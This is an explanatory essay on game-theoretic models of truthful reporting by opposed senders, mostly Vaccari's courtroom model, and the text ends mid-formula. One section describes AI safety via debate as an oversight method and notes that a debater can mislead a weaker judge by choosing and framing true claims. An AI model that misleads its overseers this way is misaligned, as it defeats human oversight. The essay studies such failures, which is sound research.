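# Truthful reporting by opposed senders who speak in turn, in courtrooms, economic models and AI debate

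## What does it mean for biased parties to report truthfully in equilibrium?

Judges, chief executives and ministers often make decisions that depend on facts other people hold. A judge did not see the crime, and a chief executive cannot inspect every division's accounts. The people who do know usually want a particular decision. The defence wants an acquittal, and the head of a division wants the new investment. Economists call this problem strategic communication and treat it as a game, meaning that each party chooses what to do in view of what the others are likely to do. Much of the literature is about whether the decision maker can arrange the conversation so that telling the truth is each informed party's best choice, even if that party cares only about the outcome.

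The economist Federico Vaccari gives an unusually definite answer in *Efficient communication in organizations* (2026). It involves two parties with opposite aims who speak one after the other.

### The parts of the game

The senders know a fact that the receiver does not, called the state and written θ. The receiver makes the decision, as the judge does in a courtroom. In Vaccari's model, θ can be any number, and its sign determines which of the receiver's two options is right. A report is also a number, written r, which literally means "the state is r." A report is therefore true when r equals θ, and the size of a lie is the distance between them.

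A lie in this sense need not deceive anybody. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leading the audience to incorrect beliefs. A receiver who expects exaggeration can discount for it and form accurate beliefs even though the sender lied.

A sender's bias is the way it leans when the receiver is close to indifferent, that is, when θ is near 0. Two senders are opposed-biased if they lean towards different decisions at that point, and like-biased if they lean towards the same one. A biased sender may still agree with the receiver in extreme cases. For example, a division head who favours an investment on thin evidence might oppose it if the figures were catastrophic.

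A sender's strategy is a complete plan that specifies a report for every possible state, including states that do not occur. The receiver's strategy specifies a decision for every report or combination of reports, based on what the receiver believes about the state after those reports. The standard solution for games of this kind is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, for which Sobel states two requirements. First, each party's strategy must be the best available given the others' strategies and, for the receiver, given its beliefs. Second, those beliefs must follow from the senders' strategies by Bayes's rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, whenever the rule applies.

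Some combinations of reports would never occur if everyone followed the equilibrium. They have probability zero, so Bayes's rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after seeing one. The belief the receiver forms in that case is called an off-path belief. A lie often produces such a combination, so whether a sender gains by lying can depend on the receiver's off-path beliefs. These beliefs can therefore determine whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium.

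A truthful equilibrium is one in which every sender reports the true state in every state and none can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The senders therefore tell the truth out of self-interest, whether or not they value honesty.

### A courtroom with numbers

Vaccari illustrates the model with a trial. The state θ is the strength of the exonerating evidence relative to the incriminating evidence. The suspect counts as innocent when θ is at least 0, and the judge wants to acquit in that case and to convict otherwise. The prosecutor and the defence both know θ exactly, which is a strong assumption. Their biases are directly opposed. Whatever the value of θ, the defence gains 1 from an acquittal and nothing from a conviction, and the prosecutor's payoffs are the reverse.

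Reporting r when the state is θ lowers a lawyer's payoff by |r − θ|, so the loss is zero for a truthful report and grows with the size of the distortion. Vaccari has in mind the effort of fabricating or tampering with evidence, the damage to a lawyer's reputation and the formal sanctions for misleading a court. The lawyer bears this loss whether or not the lie succeeds.

Winning is worth 1, so no lawyer will tell a lie that costs more than 1. A sender's reach is the most extreme report it could make before the cost of the lie exceeds the gain from winning. The defence wants to push the judge's estimate up, so its reach is θ + 1, and the prosecutor wants to push it down, so its reach is θ − 1. In the general model, the gain and the cost function can take many shapes, and the reach is the report r at which the cost C(r, θ) equals the size of the sender's stake in the decision. A report beyond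 the reach leaves the sender worse off than the truth would, even if it wins the case.

| State θ | Right verdict | Defence's reach | Prosecutor's reach | Who would profit from a lie that the judge believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | Convict | −0.4 | −2.4 | Nobody |
| −0.4 | Convict | 0.6 | −1.4 | The defence |
| 0.3 | Acquit | 1.3 | −0.7 | The prosecutor |
| 1.2 | Acquit | 2.2 | 0.2 | Nobody |

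When the evidence is lopsided, as in the first and last rows, a lie big enough to change the verdict would hurt the losing side more than winning would help it. Lying is a problem only in close cases, where θ is between −1 and 1.

### Why one sender is not enough

Suppose the judge hears only the defence and a truthful equilibrium exists. The defence then reports θ in every state, so the judge might hear any number, and no report is off-path. By Bayes's rule, a judge who hears r must therefore conclude that the state is r.

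Now let the state be −0.4. If the defence reports −0.4, the judge convicts and the defence gets 0. If it reports 0, the judge believes it and acquits. The lie lowers the defence's payoff by 0.4 and the acquittal adds 1, for a net gain of 0.6. The defence therefore lies, so the equilibrium is not truthful. The defence gains from the same lie in any state between −1 and 0. A lone prosecutor also has reason to lie. With θ at 0.3, a report of −0.1 lowers the prosecutor's payoff by 0.4, but the resulting conviction adds 1.

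Vaccari proves the general version in his first proposition, which states that no protocol with a single sender has a truthful equilibrium. The proof is the courtroom argument without the numbers. There is always some state on the wrong side of 0 from which the sender's reach extends to the right side, and a trusting receiver will act on the false report.

A judge might respond by trusting the defence less and acquitting only on a report of 1 or more. For a guilty defendant, whose θ is negative, such a report costs more than 1, so the defence does not make it. For an innocent defendant it costs at most 1, so the defence is willing to make it (and breaks even when θ is exactly 0). The verdict is then correct in every state, and the judge needs only one lawyer. But innocent defendants in close cases bear the cost of exaggerating. When θ is 0.3, the defence must report 1, at a cost of 0.7, because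 an honest report of 0.3 would bring a conviction.

### Learning the truth without hearing it

The example of the sceptical judge shows that a judge can decide correctly without truthful reports, and even without learning the state. Every state from 0 to 1 produces the same report of 1, so the judge knows that the defendant is innocent but not by how much. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), an earlier paper on two senders who report without seeing each other's reports, calls an equilibrium receiver-efficient if the receiver always chooses as a fully informed receiver would. An equilibrium is fully revealing if the receiver always learns the state itself. Full revelation is a stronger property than receiver-efficiency, and truthfulness is stronger than both.

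Full revelation doesn't require both senders to be truthful, and his earlier paper contains an equilibrium in which one of them lies. With the courtroom's numbers, the prosecutor always reports the truth, while the defence reports 1 whenever the state lies between 0 and 1, and the truth otherwise. If θ is 0.3, the prosecutor reports 0.3 and the defence reports 1. The judge learns the state from the prosecutor's report and acquits, but the defence has still lied, at a cost of 0.7.

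The defence does not save the 0.7 by reporting 0.3 as well, because the judge's off-path belief in this equilibrium leads to a conviction whenever the defence reports less than 1, even if both lawyers report 0.3. Vaccari finds that belief implausible, with good reason. To convict, the judge has to suspect that θ is negative, which means that both lawyers departed from their strategies at once and that the prosecutor gave up some of its payoff to make the defendant look more innocent. So the equilibrium is hard to believe in, even though it meets the formal definition.

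A single sender may also inflate claims. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), the sender almost always claims more than the truth, and the receiver, knowing this, discounts the claim. The receiver would discount an honest report too, so reporting honestly would hurt the sender. Kartik's example is a brokerage analyst whose firm has an underwriting relationship with the company under review, and whose recommendations tend to be high. He also describes an earlier model, written with two co-authors, in which the receiver infers the state exactly even when lying hurts the sender very little. That result requires that there be no highest possible claim, so the sender can always exaggerate further.

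In Vaccari's model, lying is wasteful even if the receiver ends up informed. The resources a manager spends on doctoring a report do nothing for the firm, and Vaccari argues that distorted evidence in court also causes delay and erodes public trust. He calls an equilibrium efficient when every party gets what it would have got if the receiver had known the state from the start, which means a correct decision and no money spent on lies. An equilibrium is efficient in this sense exactly when it is truthful. An organisation that cares only about correct decisions, and bears none of the expense of lying, could accept an untruthful equilibrium in which the receiver still decides correctly.

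### What a lie costs

The courtroom example falls between two older traditions. Kartik traces one to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. In that tradition, a sender may keep quiet but cannot lie, because the receiver can check any statement, as with a document whose signature can be verified. The other tradition began with Crawford and Sobel in 1982 and concerns cheap talk, in which any statement, true or false, costs the speaker nothing. In costly talk, which falls between the two, lying is possible, but a bigger lie costs more. Kartik suggests that lies might be costly because an audit may uncover them later, falsifying accounts takes time and effort, and, as experiments suggest, some people dislike lying.

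Varying the penalty for lying in the courtroom example shows how the regimes connect. If the penalty for a lie is k|r − θ|, where k sets its severity, the defence's reach becomes θ + 1/k. With k equal to 1, this is θ + 1, as before. With k equal to 10, the defence can stretch the truth by only 0.1, and a lone defence lawyer facing a trusting judge lies only when θ is between −0.1 and 0. This range shrinks as k grows, but no finite k eliminates it, because the penalty for a very small lie remains very small. To eliminate it, the penalty for every lie, however slight, must exceed the value of winning. Vaccari notes that any way of consulting the senders then yields the truth.

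As k falls towards 0, the reach grows without limit. At 0, a lone defence lawyer would make whichever report brought an acquittal, in every state, and the judge would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call it babbling when the senders' messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Costly talk rules out babbling, as Vaccari argues in his earlier paper. If the judge ignored every report, lying would have a cost and no benefit, so both lawyers would tell the truth, and the judge would then do better to listen.

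### Artificial debaters and the order of speaking

The same problem arises in AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions whose answers a human cannot check directly. Both systems answer the question, they take turns making short statements, and training rewards each for winning. Because the judge cannot redo the work, the method depends on the debaters' incentives to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both systems will try to tell the truth. Theorists are still working on how strong a guarantee is possible. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a protocol, for a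 limited class of problems, under which honesty is the best policy whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol they improve on guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy could be beaten by some reply, and the winning reply could depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even a correct verdict may not be enough, because a debater can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

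Debaters and trial lawyers take turns, but a receiver could also consult the parties separately. Under simultaneous reporting, each sender reports without seeing the other's report, as with two sealed letters opened together. Under sequential reporting, the first sender reports openly and the second sees that report before making its own. A simultaneous sender's strategy specifies one report for each state. The second speaker's strategy in a sequence specifies one for each combination of a state and an earlier report, so it can answer a lie differently from the truth. Vaccari calls sequential reporting by opposed-biased senders public advocacy, and this is the arrangement that he shows can sustain a truthful equilibrium between them.

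Adding a second sender also gives the judge a freedom over the verdict that is missing with one sender. If both lawyers always report the truth, their reports always match, so any disagreement is off-path and Bayes's rule does not dictate the verdict that follows it. Suppose that θ is −0.4, the prosecutor reports it accurately and the defence reports 0.2, a lie that costs 0.6. The defence comes out 0.4 ahead if the judge acquits, but loses 0.6 if the judge convicts.

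## Why is it not enough to hear both sides at the same time?

When the lawyers report simultaneously, no response to disagreement by the judge keeps both of them truthful, because a verdict that deters one lawyer from lying gives the other a reason to lie.

Suppose both lawyers are meant to report the true state, and the judge receives 0.3 from the defence and −0.3 from the prosecutor. The state might be −0.3 and the defence lying, or it might be 0.3 and the prosecutor lying. The judge receives the same reports in both cases, so he has to give the same verdict.

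If she acquits, the defence has reason to lie when the state is −0.3. The truth would bring a conviction and a payoff of 0, while a report of 0.3 would win 1 and lose 0.6 for the lie, a net gain of 0.4. If she convicts, the prosecutor has reason to lie when the state is 0.3, with the same loss and net gain. Vaccari proves the general result with reports of ε and −ε, where ε is a small positive number. As ε shrinks, the amount lost by lying falls towards zero but the value of winning does not, so for some ε one of the lawyers must gain by lying.

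As with a single lawyer, harsher penalties narrow the range of close cases in which a lawyer gains by lying, but do not eliminate it. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because however the judge weights it, one of the lawyers wins at least half the time and so gains from any lie with a penalty below 0.5. A third lawyer would make a lone liar easy to spot, but lawyers on the same side could then agree to lie together.

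### Putting the whole burden on one lawyer

The judge can still reach the right verdict every time if she accepts some lying. In the equilibrium described earlier, the prosecutor always tells the truth and the defence must report at least 1 to win an acquittal. When the client is innocent, the defence would need to exaggerate only if the prosecutor had lied. But it can't see the prosecutor's report, so it has to exaggerate in every close case.

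Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, the published version of his 2021 paper, argues that every receiver-efficient equilibrium of the simultaneous game has the same weakness. The two lawyers cannot both be truthful in every state, so in some states one must exaggerate to secure a correct verdict. The other lawyer will lose in those states anyway, so has no reason to lie and reports the truth. The exaggeration is therefore redundant, because the judge can learn what she needs to know from the honest report.

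When the state is 0.3, a judge who trusts the prosecutor's report of 0.3 will acquit even if the defence also reports 0.3 instead of 1. The defence will therefore stop exaggerating, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

This reasoning follows a principle called unprejudiced beliefs, which Bagwell and Ramey introduced in 1991. If one sender's departure from equilibrium can explain the reports, the receiver should not suppose that both senders departed. Vaccari also applies a test from Battaglini, in which the judge occasionally misreads a report. Any pair of reports can then occur, so Bayes's rule always applies. As misreadings become rarer, the chance of two at once becomes negligible compared with the chance of one, and the judge again trusts the prosecutor's 0.3. No receiver-efficient equilibrium passes either test.

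Both tests are reasonable assumptions about how a sensible judge interprets surprises, but the definition of equilibrium does not require them. The conclusion also depends on the details of the game. For example, if a lawyer can stay silent at no cost, there is an equilibrium in which one lawyer says nothing, the judge ignores that side, and she still reaches the right verdict from the other lawyer's report. This equilibrium passes the test of unprejudiced beliefs because the judge has no second report to check against the first. It fails if silence is even slightly costly for both lawyers.

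### Lawyers who sometimes lie

Vaccari also shows that an equilibrium is receiver-efficient exactly when neither lawyer randomises. If these equilibria are implausible, the lawyers must sometimes choose their reports at random.

He calls his proposed solutions adversarial equilibria and defines them by two conditions on the judge's beliefs. First, when the lawyers recommend different verdicts, a higher report from either must make acquittal look strictly better to her. Second, she must be indifferent between the verdicts if both lawyers report 0, or if each reports their reach at state 0 (1 for the defence and −1 for the prosecutor). The defence would lose by reporting 1 for a guilty client, and the prosecutor would lose by reporting −1 against a defendant whose θ is above 0, so only state 0 fits both reports.

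In the courtroom example, if positive and negative states of the same size are also equally likely, the judge follows the more extreme report. She acquits when the reports are 0.5 and −0.4, and convicts when they are 0.4 and −0.5.

Both lawyers tell the truth when θ is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. If θ is 0.6, the prosecutor needs a report below −0.6 to win, which would cost more than 1.2. In closer cases, no pair of fixed reports is stable. If θ is 0.3 and the defence tells the truth, the prosecutor can win with a report just below −0.3. The defence would then do better to exaggerate a little, and the prosecutor would go further, and so on until the defence reports 0.7. To beat that, the prosecutor would need a report too far from the truth to be worth making, so the prosecutor tells the truth. The defence then has no need to exaggerate, and the cycle starts again.

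In Vaccari's solution, each lawyer tells the truth with probability 2|θ|, which is 0.6 when θ is 0.3. The rest of the time, the defence picks a report between 0.3 and 0.7 and the prosecutor picks one between −0.7 and −0.3, with every value in the range equally likely. Each lawyer is then indifferent between lying and telling the truth. For example, a prosecutor who reports −0.5 has 0.8 deducted from its payoff for lying and wins with probability 0.8, so on average it does no better than by telling the truth and losing. The defence's average payoff is 0.6 whichever report it picks, but it would be 1 if both lawyers always told the truth.

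The figures below follow from his formulas for the courtroom example.

| State θ | Chance that a given lawyer tells the truth | Chance that both do | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 or −0.3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 or −0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 or −0.5, and beyond | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge learns the exact state whenever both reports fall on the same side of 0, because a lawyer who concedes the case is telling the truth. When the reports conflict, she knows only that the truth lies between them.

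If the lawyers differ in their stakes or their costs, the judge no longer treats their reports equally. Suppose lying costs the defence half as much as it costs the prosecutor. The defence's reach at state 0 is then 2, so a report of 2 from the defence balances only a report of −1 from the prosecutor. If each further exaggeration costs more than the last, large lies are more common than small ones, because each lawyer's lies have to keep the opponent indifferent. An opponent whose costs rise steeply will exaggerate further only if their chance of winning also rises steeply, and that requires more of the first lawyer's lies to be large.

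In this solution, the judge would do better to toss a coin when the lawyers disagree. When θ is 0.3, the lawyers recommend different verdicts only if the prosecutor lies, which happens with probability 0.4. The verdict is wrong with probability 0.32, so when the lawyers disagree, the judge is wrong four times out of five. For any close state, her error rate when they disagree is (1 + 2|θ|)/2, which is more than half except when θ is 0.

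In this example, at least, the lawyers' strategies do not appear to form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A lawyer who lies against an honest opponent always makes the more extreme claim, so an extreme report is a sign of lying. A judge who applied Bayes's rule would often side with the milder report, and the lawyers would then have no reason to keep to their strategies. The figures for how often the lawyers lie and how often the judge errs should therefore be treated with caution. The proof that two simultaneous senders cannot both be truthful does not depend on these strategies, and neither does the case against receiver-efficient equilibria.

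### Judges who investigate for themselves

If lawyers who report simultaneously leave the judge partly uninformed, she could investigate the case herself instead. In 1998 the economist Hyun Song Shin compared this inquisitorial procedure with the adversarial one, in which the judge relies on two opposed parties. He assumed that the parties could withhold evidence but not falsify it, and found that the adversarial procedure was always more informative. He suspected, however, that this result depended on the evidence being verifiable.

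In the 2021 working paper, Vaccari argues that Shin's suspicion was correct. His investigating judge receives a signal of the state with some probability, and the signal may be noisy. If the signal is likely enough to arrive and accurate enough, she does almost as well as a judge who knows the state. A judge who relies on two simultaneous reports does worse than the fully informed judge by a fixed amount, because she gets some close cases wrong. So for any finite cost of lying, a good enough investigation is more informative than the lawyers' reports. Vaccari adds that his model, if anything, favors the adversarial side, since his lawyers know the state perfectly and Shin's might not.

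This shows only that the inquisitorial procedure can be better, and Vaccari does not estimate how good a real investigation would have to be. His calculation of the shortfall relies on the mixed strategies above. It counts a case as a mistake when a lying defence defeats an honest prosecutor, but a judge using Bayes's rule might have decided those cases differently. The lawyers in this comparison also cannot answer each other. In his 2026 paper they speak in turn, and Vaccari treats his results there as an argument for adversarial courts.

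### A third option for the judge

The impossibility result also depends on the judge having only two verdicts, so that one lawyer wins however she responds to conflicting reports. Vaccari finds that adding a third, "safe" action to the model can make simultaneous reporting by opposed senders efficient.

Suppose the judge can also dismiss the case, which gives neither lawyer anything, and does so whenever the reports conflict. Lying when the state is −0.3 now costs the defence 0.6 and gains it nothing, so it would rather tell the truth and lose the case. For the same reason, the prosecutor would rather not lie at 0.3. The judge may well be willing to dismiss, because conflicting reports could leave her thinking that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she might prefer a dismissal to a verdict with an even chance of being wrong. But dismissal has to be as bad for each lawyer as losing.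 If it were worth 0.2 to them, they would gain from any lie that cost less than 0.2, so they would lie again in the closest cases.

Vaccari's "liability condition" limits the receiver's power to punish both senders in this way. With two verdicts the condition holds automatically, since a verdict that hurts one lawyer helps the other. With more than two actions it must be assumed. Without it, opposed senders can be made truthful even when they report simultaneously, so they no longer need to speak in turn.

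In an earlier version of the paper, Vaccari considers a harsher threat. The receiver can choose from a continuous range of actions, including extreme ones that damage everybody, and threatens to take an extreme action if the reports conflict. This would keep both senders truthful, but only if the receiver could commit to the threat in advance, because she would not want to carry it out once the reports had arrived. Without that commitment, a wider range of actions may not be enough to stop the lying. Vaccari cites a 2009 model by Emons and Fluet in which the decision can be any number. In that model, two opposed senders exaggerate in opposite directions, although the receiver can work out the truth from their reports.

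Whether a receiver has a suitable third option depends on the setting. A chief executive with two rival proposals may be able to fund neither, but a judge who must either convict or acquit cannot make both lawyers lose.

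## How does letting the opponent answer make truth the best policy?

If the prosecutor speaks first, in front of the defence, the defence has to exaggerate only when the prosecutor has lied, instead of in every close case. The prosecutor's lies then no longer work, so the prosecutor stops lying and the defence never has to exaggerate.

Vaccari shows this with the courtroom example, where each lawyer gains 1 from winning and loses an amount equal to the size of any lie they tell. The prosecutor reports p and the defence reports d. If p is 0 or more, the prosecutor has conceded that the defendant is innocent, and the judge acquits whatever the defence reports. If p is negative, she acquits only if d is at least the larger of 0 and p + 1.

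The figure p + 1 is the defence's reach in the state the prosecutor has claimed. If the claim is true, the defence loses as much by reporting that high as it gains from an acquittal, so it has nothing to gain overall. The floor of 0 matters only when the prosecutor claims a state below −1. Without the floor, the defence could then win while reporting that its own client is guilty.

### Working backwards

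The usual way to solve a game in which people move in turn is backward induction, which starts with the last move and works back to the first. The defence speaks last, so we start there, taking the judge's rule as given for now.

Suppose that the state is −0.4 and the prosecutor says so. To win, the defence would have to report 0.6, a lie of size 1. It would lose as much by lying as it would gain from the acquittal, and in Vaccari's equilibrium it tells the truth. In more lopsided cases, lying would leave the defence worse off. If the state is −1.4, a report of 0 is enough to win, but the defence would lose 1.4 by lying and gain only 1 from the acquittal.

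Now suppose the state is 0.2 and the prosecutor falsely reports −0.4. The defence must again report 0.6 to win, but with the state at 0.2, that exaggeration costs it only 0.4. It makes the report and wins, for a net gain of 0.6. The prosecutor loses the case and bears a cost of 0.6 for lying.

The same thing happens to every false accusation. When p is negative, p + 1 is less than 1. An innocent defendant's state is at least 0, so the defence can always reach the required report for less than 1.

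The prosecutor can foresee all this. If the defendant is innocent, a false accusation would incur the cost of lying without winning a conviction, so the prosecutor does better to concede. If the defendant is guilty, telling the truth secures a conviction without that cost, which is the prosecutor's best outcome. The prosecutor therefore tells the truth in every state, and the defence, facing only true accusations, does the same. When the state is −0.4, both lawyers report −0.4 and the judge convicts. When it is 0.2, both report 0.2 and she acquits.

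The threat of a costly reply from the defence keeps the prosecutor honest, so the defence never has to make that reply. The threat is credible because the defence gains by answering a false accusation, but the defence has to hear the accusation first. Suppose the lawyers reported simultaneously under the same rule, and the prosecutor claimed −0.4 when the state was 0.2. The defence would honestly report 0.2, which is below 0.6, so the judge would convict and the prosecutor would gain 0.4 from the lie.

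### The general result

Vaccari's Proposition 4 extends the argument to other stakes and other costs of lying. In his statement the first speaker is the one who favours the positive decision, so the signs below are reversed to fit a prosecutor who speaks first. Write R(φ) for the defence's reach in state φ, where φ is some number between the prosecutor's report p and 0. The proposition says that the following strategies form an efficient equilibrium:

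- The prosecutor reports θ in every state.
- If p is negative and θ is at least 0, the defence reports max(R(φ), θ). Otherwise it reports θ.
- The judge acquits if p is at least 0, or if d is at least max(R(φ), 0). Otherwise she convicts.

The parameter φ sets the burden of proof, and in the courtroom R(φ) is φ + 1. Under the light burden, which is the one used above, φ equals p and the defence need only show that the prosecutor lied. Under the strict burden, φ is 0 and the defence must report at least 1 to answer any accusation. That report would cost more than 1 in any guilty state, so making it proves the client's innocence. Values of φ between p and 0 give intermediate burdens.

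When the two reports differ, Bayes's rule doesn't determine the judge's beliefs, and Vaccari assigns her beliefs that justify the verdicts in the rule. In equilibrium, both lawyers tell the truth and the verdict is right for every φ, so the choice of φ matters only after someone has departed from the equilibrium.

### A light burden or a strict one?

Vaccari notes that the light burden has the advantage of lowering the second speaker's cost of proving its case. When the state is 0.2 and the prosecutor claims −0.4, clearing the client costs the defence 0.4 under the light burden and 0.8 under the strict one.

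But a prosecutor can also lie about a guilty defendant. Suppose the state is −0.5 and the prosecutor overstates the case by reporting −0.9. Vaccari does not work through this example, but the outcome follows from his rule. Under the light burden, the defence needs to report only 0.1 to win an acquittal. It loses 0.6 by doing so but gains 1 from the acquittal, so it makes the report. The defence has correctly shown that the prosecutor lied, but a guilty suspect goes free.

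Under the light burden, when the state is between −1 and 0, the prosecutor loses the case by overstating it even slightly. For example, if the state is −0.5 and the prosecutor reports −0.51, the defence has to report 0.49 to win. That misreport has a cost of 0.99, so the defence still gains slightly by making it.

The table applies the rule to the three cases and includes a burden halfway between the two for comparison. Each cell lists the report the defence needs, its cost, and the resulting verdict.

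| Case | Light burden (φ = p) | Halfway (φ = p/2) | Strict burden (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State −0.4, prosecutor reports −0.4 | 0.6, costs 1, convicted | 0.8, costs 1.2, convicted | 1, costs 1.4, convicted |
| State 0.2, prosecutor reports −0.4 | 0.6, costs 0.4, acquitted | 0.8, costs 0.6, acquitted | 1, costs 0.8, acquitted |
| State −0.5, prosecutor reports −0.9 | 0.1, costs 0.6, acquitted | 0.55, costs 1.05, convicted | 1, costs 1.5, convicted |

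The halfway burden leads to the right verdict in all three rows, but it fails in closer cases. If the state is −0.3 and the prosecutor reports −0.9, the defence can win by reporting 0.55, at a cost of 0.85.

The overstatement case also reveals what looks like a gap in the published proof. In the proposition, the defence reports the truth whenever the client is guilty. But if the state is −0.5 and the prosecutor reports −0.9, the defence gets 0 from telling the truth and 0.4 from reporting 0.1. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires each party to choose its best reply even after moves that should never happen, so the strategy as printed appears not to qualify when φ differs from 0. With the signs reversed, the relevant step of the proof shows that the defence cannot gain by lying in states below φ, but it does not cover guilty states between φ and 0, and −0.5 lies between −0.9 and 0. In an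 earlier version of the paper, Vaccari states the proposition only for the strict burden, where the gap does not arise.

The gap is easy to repair by assuming that the defence makes the winning report whenever it gains more from an acquittal than it loses by making that report. The prosecutor then has an extra reason not to exaggerate, because exaggerating would lose a case that the truth would have won. Both lawyers still tell the truth in every state, so the result holds.

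The repair does not make the light burden safer in practice, because a prosecutor who honestly misreads −0.5 as −0.51 would still lose a sound case. This mistake does no harm under the strict burden, where the lawyer of a guilty client would always lose more than they gained by reporting 1, whatever the prosecutor had said.

The saving from the light burden is also smaller than the second row of the table suggests. When the state is 0.2, the prosecutor does not need to claim −0.4. The lowest-cost accusation is just below 0. A claim of −0.01, for example, costs 0.21 and makes the light burden 0.99, almost the same as the strict one. The light burden therefore helps an innocent defendant most against large lies, which a prosecutor trying to keep the cost down would be least likely to tell.

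The choice between the burdens depends on how a judge thinks prosecutors lie. Suppose the prosecutor reports −0.4 and the defence reports 0.8. If the state were −0.4, the defence's report would be a lie of 1.2, too large to be worth telling, so the judge can infer that the prosecutor's claim is false. The state might be 0.2, meaning the prosecutor invented the charge, or −0.1, meaning the prosecutor exaggerated a sound charge and the defence took advantage of the exaggeration. A judge who assumes the charge was invented uses the light burden, and one who assumes it was exaggerated uses the strict burden.

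The prosecutor's incentives support the first assumption. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor can win by telling the truth and gains nothing by exaggerating. If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor can win only by lying. A judge who thinks people lie only to gain something should therefore acquit. A judge who thinks prosecutors make mistakes, or overstate sound cases out of habit, has a good reason to prefer the strict burden.

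### What the result assumes

Both lawyers must know the state exactly. In the earlier version, Vaccari accepts that this is unrealistic but argues that without it no arrangement could be efficient in his sense, because the judge cannot make a fully informed decision if nobody is fully informed. Lawyers with imperfect knowledge can also disagree honestly, but the strict burden treats every disagreement as evidence of a lie. If the prosecutor honestly sees −0.1 and the defence honestly sees 0.1, the defence must add 0.9 to its estimate or lose the case.

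To work out the second speaker's reach, the judge must know what it stands to gain and what lying costs it. Suppose that lying costs the defence a fifth less than she thinks. Under the light burden, the defence can then answer an honest report of −0.4 with a report of 0.6, at a cost of 0.8, and win. This works in every guilty state above −1.25. Under the strict burden it works only in guilty states above −0.25, so her mistake does less damage.

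A prosecutor who knew about the judge's mistake might even understate the case. With the state at −0.4, a report of −0.1 raises the light burden to 0.9, and the defence would have to give up 1.04 to meet it. The prosecutor gives up 0.3 and gets the conviction with a false report.

The judge does not need to know the prosecutor's costs. A false accusation fails, so any cost above zero is enough to deter it. She also does not need to estimate how many defendants are guilty, because the burden does not depend on the prior probability of guilt.

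The range of possible reports must include some that would cost a guilty client's lawyer more than an acquittal is worth. In the courtroom, this means the scale must run at least from −1 to 1. Suppose it stops at 0.8. If the defendant is guilty and the state is −0.1, the defence can make the highest possible report at a cost of 0.9 and still gain from an acquittal. If the judge acquits on a report of 0.8, some guilty defendants go free. If she refuses to, an innocent defendant whose state is 0.1 has no answer to a false accusation.

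Three possible reports can be enough instead of a continuous scale, as Vaccari shows with an example in the earlier version. In a courtroom, the three would be reporting guilt, reporting innocence, and claiming innocence more emphatically. Making the emphatic claim harms the defence more than an acquittal benefits it if the client is guilty, and less if the client is innocent. If the prosecutor falsely reports guilt, the defence makes the emphatic claim and the judge acquits. The prosecutor therefore tells the truth, and the defence does not use the emphatic claim.

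The argument assumes that telling the truth is free. If just appearing in court is expensive, the parties cannot all do as well as they would with a judge who already knew the facts. The main analysis also gives the judge only two possible decisions. With a suitable third option, she could get the truth even if the lawyers reported simultaneously.

Vaccari's result does not require the judge to commit to a rule in advance, because each verdict is the one she wants to give when the time comes, given her beliefs. It also requires no mediator and no second round of speeches. The result holds even if the lawyers can stay silent or speak vaguely, as long as doing so costs them something and the judge holds it against them.

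Either lawyer can go first. If the defence opens, the burden passes to the prosecutor, who under the strict version must report −1 or less to win a conviction. In equilibrium, both lawyers tell the truth whoever goes first, but the order determines who would have to pay to correct a false report.

### Could the lawyers settle on something else?

The proposition proves that this protocol (the way the conversation is arranged) has a truthful equilibrium. The protocol can have other equilibria too, so the proposition does not prove that opposed lawyers who speak in turn will always tell the truth. Vaccari's claim of uniqueness is that this is the only simple protocol with a truthful equilibrium that also resists collusion.

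The wasteful equilibrium of the simultaneous game survives when the lawyers take turns. If the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits only when the defence reports at least 1, the defence still has to exaggerate. When the state is 0.3, the defence must report 1 to win a case that the prosecutor has already conceded, and the exaggeration lowers its payoff by 0.7.

This equilibrium rests on the same implausible belief as the simultaneous version, but the beliefs behind the truthful equilibrium are easier to defend. Suppose the prosecutor reports −0.4 under the light burden. If the defence answers with 0.6, the judge can assume that only the prosecutor departed from its strategy. If the defence answers with 0.3, she can assume that only the defence did, because a defence lawyer with an innocent client would have answered with 0.6.

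The truthful equilibrium is also at least as good for everybody as the wasteful one. In state 0.3 the defence gets 1 instead of 0.3, while in both equilibria the prosecutor loses the case and the judge is right. Parties who could talk beforehand would have no reason to choose the wasteful equilibrium. This is a good reason to expect the truthful one, but it doesn't prove that other equilibria, including ones with more plausible beliefs, can be ruled out. The judge makes no binding announcement of the burden, so the result depends on both lawyers expecting her to apply it.

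### When the decision can be any number

A judge who awards damages has more than two options. Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* had already found a truthful equilibrium for a case of this kind in 2009. In the model, an arbiter sets the amount a defendant will pay a plaintiff, and both parties know the correct figure. Each unit of money is worth 1 to whoever gets or keeps it. Distorting the figure costs half the square of the distortion, so small lies cost very little and large ones cost a lot. A party that testifies also pays a fixed cost.

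If the arbiter hears only the plaintiff, then in the equilibrium where lying costs least, the plaintiff overstates the damages by 1 and the arbiter subtracts 1. If both parties report at the same time, each distorts the figure by 0.5 in its own favour and the arbiter takes the average. He learns the truth in both cases. The lies cost 0.5 when one party testifies and a combined 0.25 when both do, because a party whose report counts for less has less reason to distort it.

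When the plaintiff testifies first and the defendant can respond, there is an equilibrium in which neither lies. If the plaintiff exaggerates, the defendant understates in reply, and the arbiter's rule for combining the two reports brings the award back to the correct figure. When the plaintiff's report A is higher than the defendant's report B, he awards

B + 1 − e^(−(A − B)).

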